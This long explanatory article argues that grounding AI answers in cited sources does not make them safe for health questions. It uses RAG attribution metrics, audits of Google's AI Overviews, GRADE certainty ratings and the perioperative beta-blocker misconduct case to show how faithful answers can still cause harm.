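# Source grounding as a safety criterion for AI answers

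## Grounding and the argument that it makes answers safe

Source grounding means basing an AI system's answer on identified text, usually shown to the reader as citations. For example, a search engine gives a grounded answer when it responds to a question about a medicine with a paragraph that links to a hospital's website and a journal article. Developers adopted grounding to stop language models from inventing facts. Faithfulness to sources is not the same as safety, although many people now treat a faithful, well-sourced answer as a safe one. The difference matters most on health questions, where a reader may act within minutes and the wrong action can injure someone.

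### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Most grounded answers come from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a language model writes its answer from documents found by a search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the basic design. Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts a collection of documents into short passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and picks the passages that match it best (five or ten in the original experiments). It puts the question and those passages in the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model writes an answer. Many current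 products search the live web or a licensed library instead, and instruct the model to cite the passage behind each statement.

In the version of the 2020 design that uses one passage for a whole answer, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is how well the passage matches the question, and the second is how likely the model is to write that answer given the passage. Neither factor measures whether the passage is correct or whether it suits the person asking. Correctness and suitability affect the answer only through the choice of documents and the training examples.

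The second factor also draws on parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training rather than from the supplied text. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. So a RAG answer combines retrieved text with parametric knowledge, and its citations don't prove that every sentence came from the cited sources.

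Lewis and colleagues objected to models that rely on parametric knowledge alone because nobody can easily update what such a model has stored or see where an answer came from, and because the model may produce "hallucinations", fluent statements with no basis. Retrieval helped with hallucinations. When human evaluators compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, they judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. A statement counted as factual if trusted external sources could corroborate it. This standard is reasonable for quiz questions, and people later applied it to medicine. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reported a significant reduction in dialogue as well.

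### Where people meet grounded answers

The largest audience is in web search. Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear with search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, has more than 1 billion, according to the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. But Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October in the data firm Similarweb's sample.

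General chatbots, many of which can search the web before they answer, are the other public route. Google's Gemini app alone has passed 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, and some had trouble affording or reaching care. Chatbots don't search before every answer, so the share of adults who got grounded health answers this way is at most 32%.

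The best-documented AI tool for clinicians is OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions using RAG over curated sources, with explicit citations, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. A study in *JAMA*, summarized in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), covered 952,008 US clinicians who sent the platform about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* classes 51.9% of the queries as clinical decision making, mostly about treatment and management. The share of questions about fields outside the clinician's own ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty and was highest in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence,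 although usage counts leave less room for a favorable interpretation than quality ratings would.

### What "safe" means, and which failure is at issue

A statement is attributable to a source if one can truthfully say "according to this source" before it. An answer's faithfulness score is the share of its claims that the supplied passages support. A reputable source is one people trust because of who publishes it, such as a journal, a guideline body or a hospital, regardless of the strength of the particular claim.

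An answer is safe to act on if acting on it, as the reader is likely to understand it, is not expected to leave them worse off than their best realistic option. Because the standard concerns expected outcomes, a patient who has a rare reaction to a sensible treatment did not get unsafe advice. The comparison with the best realistic option makes the standard demanding. If someone with appendicitis reads that a heating pad eases abdominal pain, the pad may well feel better than nothing, but the person needs a hospital. However, the standard counts only options that the person realistically has. Some of the people in KFF's poll turned to a chatbot partly because care was hard to get, and they may not be able to see a doctor the next morning.

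A grounded-but-harmful failure is an answer that is not safe to act on, even though reputable sources support every claim in it. It is easy to confuse with three more familiar faults.

One failure is the fabricated claim, such as a date, dose or causal link that appears in the answer but in none of the retrieved passages. Retrieval makes these claims rarer but does not eliminate them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. Another failure is the fabricated citation, which points to a paper or page that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, even when they had real search results.

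A real citation can also fail to support its claim, so checking that the reference exists is not enough. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, used a language model to compare 4,649 real citations with the claims attached to them. The model judged that 15.9% did not support the claim, though it read only titles and abstracts and may have missed support in the full text.

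Anyone who reads the sources can, in principle, catch fabricated claims, fabricated citations and citations that don't support the claims attached to them. But a harmful answer passes all of these checks if its sources support it. An answer can also fail a check without being harmful, since an unsupported sentence may be true.

### The argument and its five unstated premises

The reasoning that leads from grounding to safety is short:

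1. The cited sources support every claim in the answer.
2. Those sources are reputable.
3. Therefore the answer is safe to act on.

Few people say outright that grounding makes answers safe, but OpenEvidence came close in a July 2026 press release. It described the high-stakes decisions clinicians make with its product as "sourced, cited, and grounded in peer-reviewed medical literature". The release does not use the word "safe", but it offers the sourcing as a reason for trust when a patient's care is at stake. The editorial that *JAMA* ran beside the usage study was more careful. According to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), the editorial warned that a reference guarantees neither a correct interpretation nor a correct application to the patient.

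As it stands, the argument doesn't show that grounded answers are safe. Its premises concern whether the source text supports the answer and whether the publisher is reputable, while safety concerns what happens to a person. The argument needs five more premises to connect them, and for each one it is easy to invent a sentence that is faithful to its source and still causes harm.

First, the source has to be right. An answer might say "A daily vitamin E capsule lowers the risk of a heart attack" and cite an article in a respected journal, even though larger and better trials later found no such effect. The answer would reproduce the article accurately and still misinform the reader. The journal's reputation is weak protection because good journals publish tentative findings as well as firm ones. The reader needs to know the certainty of evidence, meaning how confident one can be that the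 true effect lies close to the estimate, or on one side of a stated threshold. GRADE, the system mostly used in medicine, rates this certainty on a scale from high to very low.

A correct source may not apply to the person asking. A package leaflet could support the statement "Adults can take up to 4 grams of acetaminophen a day", but that statement is a bad guide for a woman with severe liver disease. Evidence is applicable if it holds for the person, treatment, comparison and outcome in question. (GRADE calls a shortfall in applicability "indirectness".) Retrieval can't be relied on to find applicable evidence, because the search uses the question as she typed it, and she may not have mentioned her liver disease.

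The argument also assumes that the answer leaves out nothing material. A man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what will help a sprained ankle and reads, "Ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sprain." This is true, even for him, but the answer doesn't mention that ibuprofen also raises his risk of a serious bleed. Harm caused by leaving out something the answer should have said is a harm of omission. Some faithfulness checks exclude omissions by design. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, does not count omission as a faithfulness failure, on the ground that such an answer "invents nothing". That definition is defensible, and the paper counts dangerous answers separately, but the faithfulness result alone does not show that the answers are safe.

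Even complete and applicable facts do not settle what to do. An answer might tell a man whose cancer leaves him perhaps a year to live, "The operation halves your risk of a stroke over the next five years, and 3 in 100 patients have a stroke or die within a month of it." He would take on all of the risk now and get little of the benefit. Recommending the operation also requires the premise that its benefits outweigh its harms for him, compared with his other options. That depends on his prospects and what he cares about, and a published source is unlikely to contain either.

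Finally, the reader has to understand the answer as it was meant. "Inject one dose biweekly" is faithful to a source that means every two weeks, but a reader who takes it to mean twice a week injects four times the intended amount. Most misreadings are subtler. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that answers can be literally accurate, cite their sources and still leave patients with a very different impression from the one they would get by reading those sources.

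The argument roughly works when all five premises hold. If the source is right and its evidence fits the person, the claims are true of that person. If nothing material is missing and the balance favors acting, then acting is a good choice, and a reader who understands the answer will make it. The premises often hold without anyone checking them. They probably do for a healthy adult who asks how often to get a tetanus booster and reads the interval from the current national guideline. The inference is therefore a rule of thumb with exceptions, and it matters how often they occur and whether anyone would notice. A faithfulness score alone won't reveal them, because a harmless answer and the advice about ibuprofen can both score 100%.

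### Why the inference is attractive

Checking whether a passage supports an answer is easy. A person or another language model can compare the two without knowing anything about the patient. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a routine that splits an answer flagged by a detector into single claims, checks each against the retrieved source, and removes or rewrites any that lack support.

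Checking harm means finding out who read the answer, what they did next, and what would have happened if they had read something else. Even the *JAMA* study, with its 271 million questions, could not determine whether the answers were right or whether care improved, as Nonalgorithmic points out. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak) notes a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on the clinical tools generally. Asking users is a poor substitute. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but the man with the sprained ankle would probably have told a pollster the same thing, because he has no way of knowing what the answer left out.

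Grounding makes invented doses and studies rarer, and because these are dangerous, it should prevent some injuries, other things being equal. Citations also let a skeptical reader open the source. Faithfulness to sources and safety can also occur together. When the MAM-AI developers compared candidate models, the one they had chosen because it gave fewer dangerous answers also scored better on faithfulness. That is one comparison in one system, but it is what a defender of grounding would predict. These reasons support the claim that grounding makes answers safer. The conclusion of the argument above, that a grounded answer is safe, is a stronger claim.

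*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of RAG systems in health care and found that 41 evaluated grounding or faithfulness, while 45 included a formal safety evaluation. Researchers have therefore not simply replaced safety evaluation with easier tests of grounding. But 140 of the 157 studies ran entirely offline, where answers could not affect patients.

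## What attribution scores measure

An attribution score measures how much of an answer its sources support. Researchers compute it in several ways, and what they count can change the result by tens of percentage points. The scores work well for detecting invented claims, but they use almost no information about the reader, so even a perfect score supports only limited conclusions about safety.

### The "according to" test

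Several of the scores build on one definition. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, set out when a sentence is "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. They consider a sentence *s* that a system writes in a context *c*, which consists of the earlier conversation and the time. The sentence is AIS if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies some source text *P* along with the sentence.
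2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
3. That meaning can stand alone as a statement, which someone could understand without the conversation once they know the time.
4. A generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*", with *s* spelled out in full.

The spelled-out version is called an explicature. In the paper's example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "He was 25 years old." That sentence doesn't identify the person or the date, so the statement to compare with the source is its explicature, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The source, a Wikipedia paragraph, gives his date of birth as February 25, 1943, and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but a hearer could calculate it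 from the dates and would affirm the statement, so it passes.

A sentence can be AIS only if its explicature is true or false. This rules out questions and, read literally, commands such as "See a doctor", although a rater could recast that command as "You should see a doctor". The gap is small for answers about pop music but larger for answers about health, where readers often act on instructions.

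The generic hearer is an idealized ordinary reader. Rashkin and colleagues model two people who exchange text and know nothing else about each other, and they treat time as the only fact outside the text that affects its meaning. A patient's age, pregnancy or other medicines are therefore part of the test only if someone typed them into the conversation. Rashkin and colleagues note that more complex settings may need a richer notion of context.

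To apply the definition, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine paid annotators and had five of them judge each example. The annotators first read the output without its source and decided whether they understood it. Then they saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the output. Under their instructions, output that misrepresented the source through misleading wording or missing context was not fully attributable. Suppose a source reports that a drug prevented strokes in people who had already had one, and an answer says only that it prevents strokes. A careful annotator should fail that answer. But the annotators had no reason to look for context that the source itself lacked. They could also set aside an example if understanding its source took expert knowledge, as it would for many clinical papers.

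Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to other measures and avoided judging whether a statement was factual. A sentence can therefore pass when its source is wrong, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) also notes, or when the source is about a different drug from the one the reader takes.

### From single sentences to a score

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used the AIS test to define two scores for answers with citations. Citation recall concerns the statements:

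citation recall = statements that their own citations fully support / all statements about the external world

Citation precision concerns the citations:

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support the statement they are attached to. T_ps is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does alone. Without T_ps, a system would lose points for combining two pages that each support half of a statement.

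Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has two citations, each of which supports half of it. The second has one citation, which doesn't support it, and the third has none. Recall is 1/3, because only the first sentence is fully supported, and precision is 2/3, because two of the three citations support their sentence. Both numbers are needed, since a system could achieve high recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence. Liu and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

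In early 2023, annotators working for Liu and colleagues found an average citation recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5% across four search products. Those products have changed a great deal since, but it is still instructive that answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (r = −0.96). The researchers suspected that some systems achieved high precision by copying or closely paraphrasing web pages, which made the citations accurate even when the copied text had little to do with the question.

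The faithfulness score ignores which citation belongs to which sentence and compares the whole answer with all of the retrieved passages. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, showed how to compute it without human annotators. They first give a language model the question and the answer, and it rewrites each sentence as one or more short statements. Then they give the model the passages and the list of statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and a verdict of yes or no on whether the passages support it. If S is the set of statements and V is the set with a yes, the score is

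F = |V| / |S|

The question appears in the first prompt, where it helps to spell out the statements, but not in the second, where the model judges them.

Es and colleagues tested the method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. It picked the same answer as human annotators in 95% of comparisons. But the comparisons were easy, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair from the page and the other without it, and the pages covered events after the model's training data ended.

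Automatic judges do less well on harder material, and they err in both directions. The scoring method in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It was often too strict about precision because its model could not recognize partial support. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, describe the opposite error in medical question answering. They class 33.9% of one system's responses as "lucky guesses", in which the retrieved passages did not contain the answer but the response still scored well for adherence to them. (They looked for the answer with measures of word overlap and similarity, which may have missed passages that put it differently.)

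### How removing a warning raises the score

Even a judge that made no mistakes could reward the wrong change to an answer. Suppose a woman asks, "How can I ease the pain in my calf? It started after a long flight." The system retrieves some passages about self-care from a hospital's page on muscle cramps, and its answer makes five claims:

1. Muscle cramps are a common cause of calf pain.
2. Stretching the calf can relieve a cramp.
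3. A warm towel can ease the soreness afterward.
4. Most cramps pass within minutes.
5. You should see a doctor today if the calf is swollen or warm.

The passages support the answer's first four claims but contain nothing about the fifth, the warning, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. If the developer deletes the warning, the score rises to 4/4, or 1.0. But a swollen, warm calf after a long flight can mean a blood clot, which can kill if it travels to the lungs. Without the warning, the user might stay home and treat her calf with a warm towel.

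Removing an unsupported claim from any answer raises the score from |V|/|S| to |V|/(|S| − 1), as long as the passages support at least one other claim. Adding supported claims also raises the score. With five more supported facts about cramps, the original answer would score 9/10 with the warning still in it. Every claim has the same weight, so a warning about a clot counts as much as a remark about warm towels.

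The score correctly counts the fifth claim as unsupported by the passages. If that claim had been an invented dose, deleting it would have made the answer safer, but the score would have risen by the same amount as it does when the actual claim is deleted. The repair routine in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which removes or rewrites claims that lack support, could not distinguish the two cases by support alone either.

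A good developer would respond by improving the retrieval. The hospital's page probably has a section on when to seek help, and if the system had retrieved it, all five claims would have had support and the full answer would have scored 1.0. But the answer without the warning would also have scored 1.0, so including the most important sentence would at best leave the score unchanged.

Es and colleagues' second score, answer relevance, is meant to penalize incomplete answers. A model generates questions that the answer could be responding to, and the score is their similarity to the real question. This would catch an answer that strayed to an unrelated topic. It is unlikely to catch the missing warning, since four sentences about calf cramps would still suggest a question about calf pain.

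### What the scores show on real medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven language models with a pipeline they built called SourceCheckup. They used 800 questions meant to represent common medical queries, which produced 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the response that cited them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained an unsupported statement. GPT-4o is an old model now, so these figures are best read as describing models of its generation.

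*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, an earlier preprint by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), describes the pipeline in detail and reports a separate run with five models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4 wrote each question from a web page on Mayo Clinic's site, the clinical reference UpToDate or the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. The model under test answered and listed its sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into statements and checked each one against every source. A statement counted as supported if at least one source supported it. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time.

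In that run, GPT-4 with web browsing fully supported close to 80% of its responses to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% for questions from r/AskDocs. Wu and colleagues point out that the forum questions are more open-ended and may contain false premises. The forum questions are also closer to what patients ask, which suggests that tests built from reference pages overstate how well the systems support their answers.

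Unsupported statements were also concentrated in certain responses. The browsing model averaged about six statements per response, and 69% of its statements had support. If the unsupported statements had been scattered at random, about 10% of responses would have been fully supported, but 54% were. Part of this concentration came from the more than 20% of responses that listed no sources. The same statement-level average can therefore come from a system that usually cites well but sometimes cites nothing, or from one that gets something wrong in nearly every answer.

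Wu and colleagues chose to test whether sources support a claim, rather than whether the claim is correct, because medical experts can disagree about what is true and readers who can access the source can judge for themselves. They warn that a system could score perfectly by quoting its sources verbatim, and they recommend using the score alongside other measures of quality.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

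Two research teams audited AI Overviews in 2026 and reached very different figures. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries, more than half of them about sports, over 40 days in March and April, and received 7,583 Overviews. A language model split these into claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the Overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% failed this check. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about the remaining 1.4%.

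Xu and colleagues call the largest of these groups "omitted" and describe omission as the dominant failure. They use "omitted" to mean that the source does not contain the claim. An Overview that left out a vital warning would not add to the 11.0%, because there would be no claim to check.

The figure may also overstate how many claims were invented. The team did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some Overviews also reported live weather that had changed by the time the crawler reached the cited page.

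The audit scored the credibility of the cited websites separately, using a scale that combines expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and fidelity to the source are largely independent, but they don't report a correlation between the two. If they are right, choosing more credible websites won't by itself make the summaries more faithful, and a faithful summary doesn't show that the websites were credible. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) records both for each claim, checking whether the cited evidence supports it and whether that evidence comes from a credible source.

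Health scored higher than any other category in this audit, with 94.8% of claims consistent with their sources, but only 74 of the Overviews were about health. More importantly, the prompt used to extract claims excluded advice, instructions and recommendations to the reader, so the health score does not cover the sentences that tell people what to do.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied only health questions. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They found 12,175 checkable statements with citations, and a classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of them. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

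The same product scored about 95% on health in one audit and about 57% in the other. Much of the gap may come from the questions. HealthBench questions have a median length of 31 words and often describe a person's situation, while trending searches are mostly a few words long. The audits also counted claims differently. Xu and colleagues checked a claim against everything the Overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues scored a statement only if Google had attached a citation to it. Agnoli and colleagues also scored advice, which the other audit's extraction prompt would have discarded. In one of their examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

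The support rate also depends on which statements are counted. Agnoli and colleagues found another 4,996 factual statements with no citation and left them out of the rate. Citation recall, as Liu and colleagues define it, would count them as failures, which would lower the corrected figure from 57% to about 40% with no change in the answers. A grounding score therefore means little without its rules for what counts as a claim, which sources the judge reads, and how uncited sentences are scored.

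### The argument from missing inputs

Better rules and better judges could resolve most of these disagreements, but attribution scores would still not measure whether a source is adequate for the user's context and intended action. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates that question from whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Attribution scores measure support, and they are calculated without the facts needed to judge adequacy.

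Suppose two men type the same question, asking what will help a sprained ankle. One takes warfarin and the other takes no medicines, but neither mentions this. The system retrieves the same passages for both and gives both the same answer, "Ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sprain." This is reasonable advice for the man who takes no medicines, but it puts the man on warfarin at risk of a serious bleed.

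An attribution score is a function f(*a*, *P*) of the answer *a* and the passages *P*. The two men have the same answer and the same passages, so they have the same score, and at any threshold both answers pass or both fail. A more accurate judge would not help, because the fact that distinguishes the men is not in the judge's input. Adding the question as a third input would not help either, since both men asked the same one.

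In practice the two men might see differently worded answers. When Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for the same query on different dates, only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text. The scores could therefore differ a little by chance, but that variation has nothing to do with warfarin, so it can't help identify which man is at risk.

"Ibuprofen relieves the pain, but don't take it with a blood thinner unless your doctor agrees" would serve both men well, so the argument does not show that a single answer must fail one of them. But the score doesn't reward a system for including the warning. If the passages contain the warning, the answer scores 1.0 with or without it, and if they don't, adding it lowers the score. The argument also doesn't rule out that higher scores go with less harm across many questions. That is a matter for evidence, although Agnoli and colleagues found no relation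 between grounding and their physician-based scores for accuracy and completeness.

If the man instead writes, "I take warfarin. What will help a sprained ankle?", the search can find passages about warfarin and painkillers, and the model can give him a different answer than it gives the other man. The score can then differ too, because its inputs can differ.

Whether it differs in the right direction depends on the wording of the answer. Suppose he asks, "I take warfarin. Can I use ibuprofen for a sprain?" and the system replies, "Yes, you can." Under the AIS definition, the question is part of the context, and the explicature is roughly "Someone who takes warfarin can use ibuprofen for a sprain." A passage that only describes how ibuprofen relieves sprains doesn't support that, so a careful rater would fail the answer. The faithfulness score might also count the answer as unsupported, if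 the model that splits the answer into statements includes the warfarin. If it doesn't, the judging step has no information about the warfarin, because its prompt leaves out the question.

But if the system replies, "Ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sprain", that sentence means the same thing whether or not the user mentioned warfarin. The passage supports it, so the answer scores 1.0 even though the user supplied the fact that makes it dangerous.

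## Certainty of evidence and whether the source is right

An attribution score does not measure whether the source is true, and a publisher's reputation is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true. GRADE is a method for judging single claims, but it requires information that a retrieved passage often lacks.

### How GRADE rates certainty

Methodologists and clinicians began work on GRADE in 2000, and more than 100 organizations, including the World Health Organization, now use or endorse it. Guyatt (2025) concedes in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that two decades of separate papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organized. *The BMJ* therefore published a seven-part restatement, Core GRADE, in 2025.

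Raters first frame a question with four parts: a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, among adults having major surgery, does starting a beta-blocker rather than a placebo change how many die within 30 days? Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) give detailed guidance on framing such questions.

Next, the raters choose the outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, stroke or pain. Each outcome gets its own rating, because the same trial can be reliable about one and unreliable about another. For example, an assessor who knows which patients got the drug may judge their pain differently, but is unlikely to record deaths incorrectly.

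The starting level depends on the study design. Randomized trials start at high certainty. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who didn't, start at low, because the two groups often differ in ways that statistical adjustment misses. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the level:

1. Risk of bias: the studies had flaws that could push the results in one direction, such as losing track of many patients.
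2. Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
3. Indirectness: the studies don't match the question, for example because the patients were much younger.
4. Imprecision: the studies were too small to pin the effect down.
5. Publication bias: studies with disappointing results probably never appeared in print.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how raters handle a mixture of sound and flawed trials. If the flawed trials carry most of the weight in the pooled result, raters lower the certainty. If the sound trials carry enough weight and give a clearly different result, they use only those. For instance, six flawed trials suggested that corticosteroids shorten hospital stays for pneumonia by 4.4 days, while three sound trials, with more than three times as many patients, suggested 1.0 day. An answer that cited the flawed trials could be entirely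 faithful to them and still overstate the benefit fourfold.

Publication bias is especially hard to address through retrieval because a search can't find unpublished reports. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A system that retrieved every published report would therefore find 48 positive trials out of 51, although the FDA considered only about half of the 74 positive. Its answer could be misleading even if it cited all 51 reports accurately.

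Raters can also raise the level, mainly for observational studies without serious flaws. They consider going up one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, or two if the risk changes more than fivefold, because hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all of such a large effect. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which would justify going up one level. Raters can also raise the level for a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect. A gradient can also be misleading. For example, pancreatic cancer once seemed to rise with coffee drinking because heavy smokers also drank more coffee. The original GRADE system also lets raters raise the level when the remaining biases would probably have hidden an effect rather than created one. In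 Core GRADE, raters instead consider the direction of bias when deciding whether to lower the level.

The result is one of four levels for each outcome. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, match each level to plain wording, which for a drug that seems to reduce deaths would be roughly as follows:

| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces deaths |
| Moderate | The drug likely reduces deaths |
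| Low | The drug may reduce deaths |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the drug reduces deaths |

So "likely" and "may" carry specific information here, and a summary that drops them changes the claim.

### "The trial found 20% fewer deaths"

Suppose a retrieval system finds a report of one randomized trial of a new drug. In the comparison group, 100 of every 1,000 patients died. The relative risk, which is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, was 0.80, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.07. That interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. To convert these figures into deaths, multiply the baseline risk by the relative risk minus one:

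- Best estimate: 100 × (0.80 − 1) = 20 fewer deaths per 1,000
- Lower end: 100 × (0.60 − 1) = 40 fewer
- Upper end: 100 × (1.07 − 1) = 7 more

The system writes, "The trial found 20% fewer deaths." The trial report supports this sentence, so it scores 1.0 for grounding. But the trial's results are also compatible with the drug causing 7 more deaths per 1,000 people.

A GRADE rater would start at high certainty, because the trial was randomized, and then choose a threshold. Guyatt and colleagues recommend considering the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would see as important. Suppose the rater sets it at 10 deaths per 1,000. The best estimate of 20 fewer exceeds that, so the rater judges how certain it is that the reduction is important. The interval includes reductions smaller than 10, so the rater lowers the rating to moderate or lower.

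If the rater sets the threshold at 5 deaths per 1,000 instead, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, since 7 is more than 5. Raters usually take off two levels for that, which brings the rating down to low. If nobody knows whether a quarter of the trial's patients lived, the rater would probably take off another level for risk of bias. The rating is then low with the first threshold and very low with the second. Under the second, the plain wording would be "We are very uncertain whether the drug reduces deaths", which is a much weaker claim than "20% fewer deaths".

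An attribution score gives the system no reason to prefer the cautious sentence. The trial report states the relative risk but probably doesn't include a GRADE rating, since raters usually produce one later, when they review all the evidence. Adding "but this evidence is of low certainty" could therefore lower the score, just as the warning about a blood clot did.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

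The European guidance on beta-blockers shows how long a reputable source can stay wrong. These drugs slow the heart, and cardiologists hoped that starting them shortly before an operation would prevent heart attacks and deaths. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology gave this its strongest recommendation, class I, for patients with ischemic heart disease who were having high-risk surgery (Cole and Francis, 2014, *Perioperative β blockade*).

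Its main support came from two of the Dutch DECREASE trials, led by Don Poldermans. The trials lost their credibility in 2011 because of research misconduct. Investigators at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam concluded that the data of one DECREASE study were fictitious, and that the committee supposed to have judged the outcomes of another had never existed. They did not examine the first trial, from 1999, because their inquiry went back only ten years. The BMJ's *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* reported that Poldermans had also chaired the committee that wrote the guideline.

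Cole, Francis and their colleagues at Imperial College London then pooled the nine trials from outside the DECREASE family, in a meta-analysis that first appeared in 2013. Of 5,264 patients assigned to beta-blockers, 162 died, compared with 129 of 5,265 assigned to placebo. That is about 31 deaths per 1,000 instead of 25, a relative risk of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.60). The two DECREASE trials had pointed the other way, with a relative risk of 0.42, although their interval was so wide (0.15 to 1.23) that it included some harm. (Cole and Francis later gave the number of credible trials as 11, which was the total with the two DECREASE trials included.)

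The nine trials also found fewer nonfatal heart attacks but more strokes in patients given beta-blockers. The sentence "Beta-blockers prevent heart attacks around surgery" would therefore have been well supported even if the drugs were increasing deaths. This is why GRADE raters choose the outcomes before they look at the results.

The class I recommendation stood until July 31, 2014, more than two years after the misconduct became public. In the meantime, the society issued a joint statement with two American heart organizations saying that doctors should decide case by case and not start the drugs routinely. But during that whole period, an AI system that cited the 2009 guideline for "Start a beta-blocker before high-risk surgery if the patient has ischemic heart disease" would have been faithful to a leading medical society's current recommendation.

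A copy of *Guidelines for pre-operative cardiac risk assessment and perioperative cardiac management* (2009) downloaded in 2022 has the joint statement in front of the guideline. A person who opens the file will probably see the statement, but a retrieval system that splits the file into 100-word passages may retrieve the recommendation without it.

#### The dispute over the size of the harm

The Imperial group estimated that not starting surgical patients on beta-blockers could prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. They took 21%, the reduction implied by their meta-analysis, of the 47,286 deaths within 30 days of intermediate- or high-risk operations, which gives about 9,900. This assumes that every one of those patients would otherwise have started a beta-blocker, so "up to" is essential, but *The BMJ*'s headline left it out.

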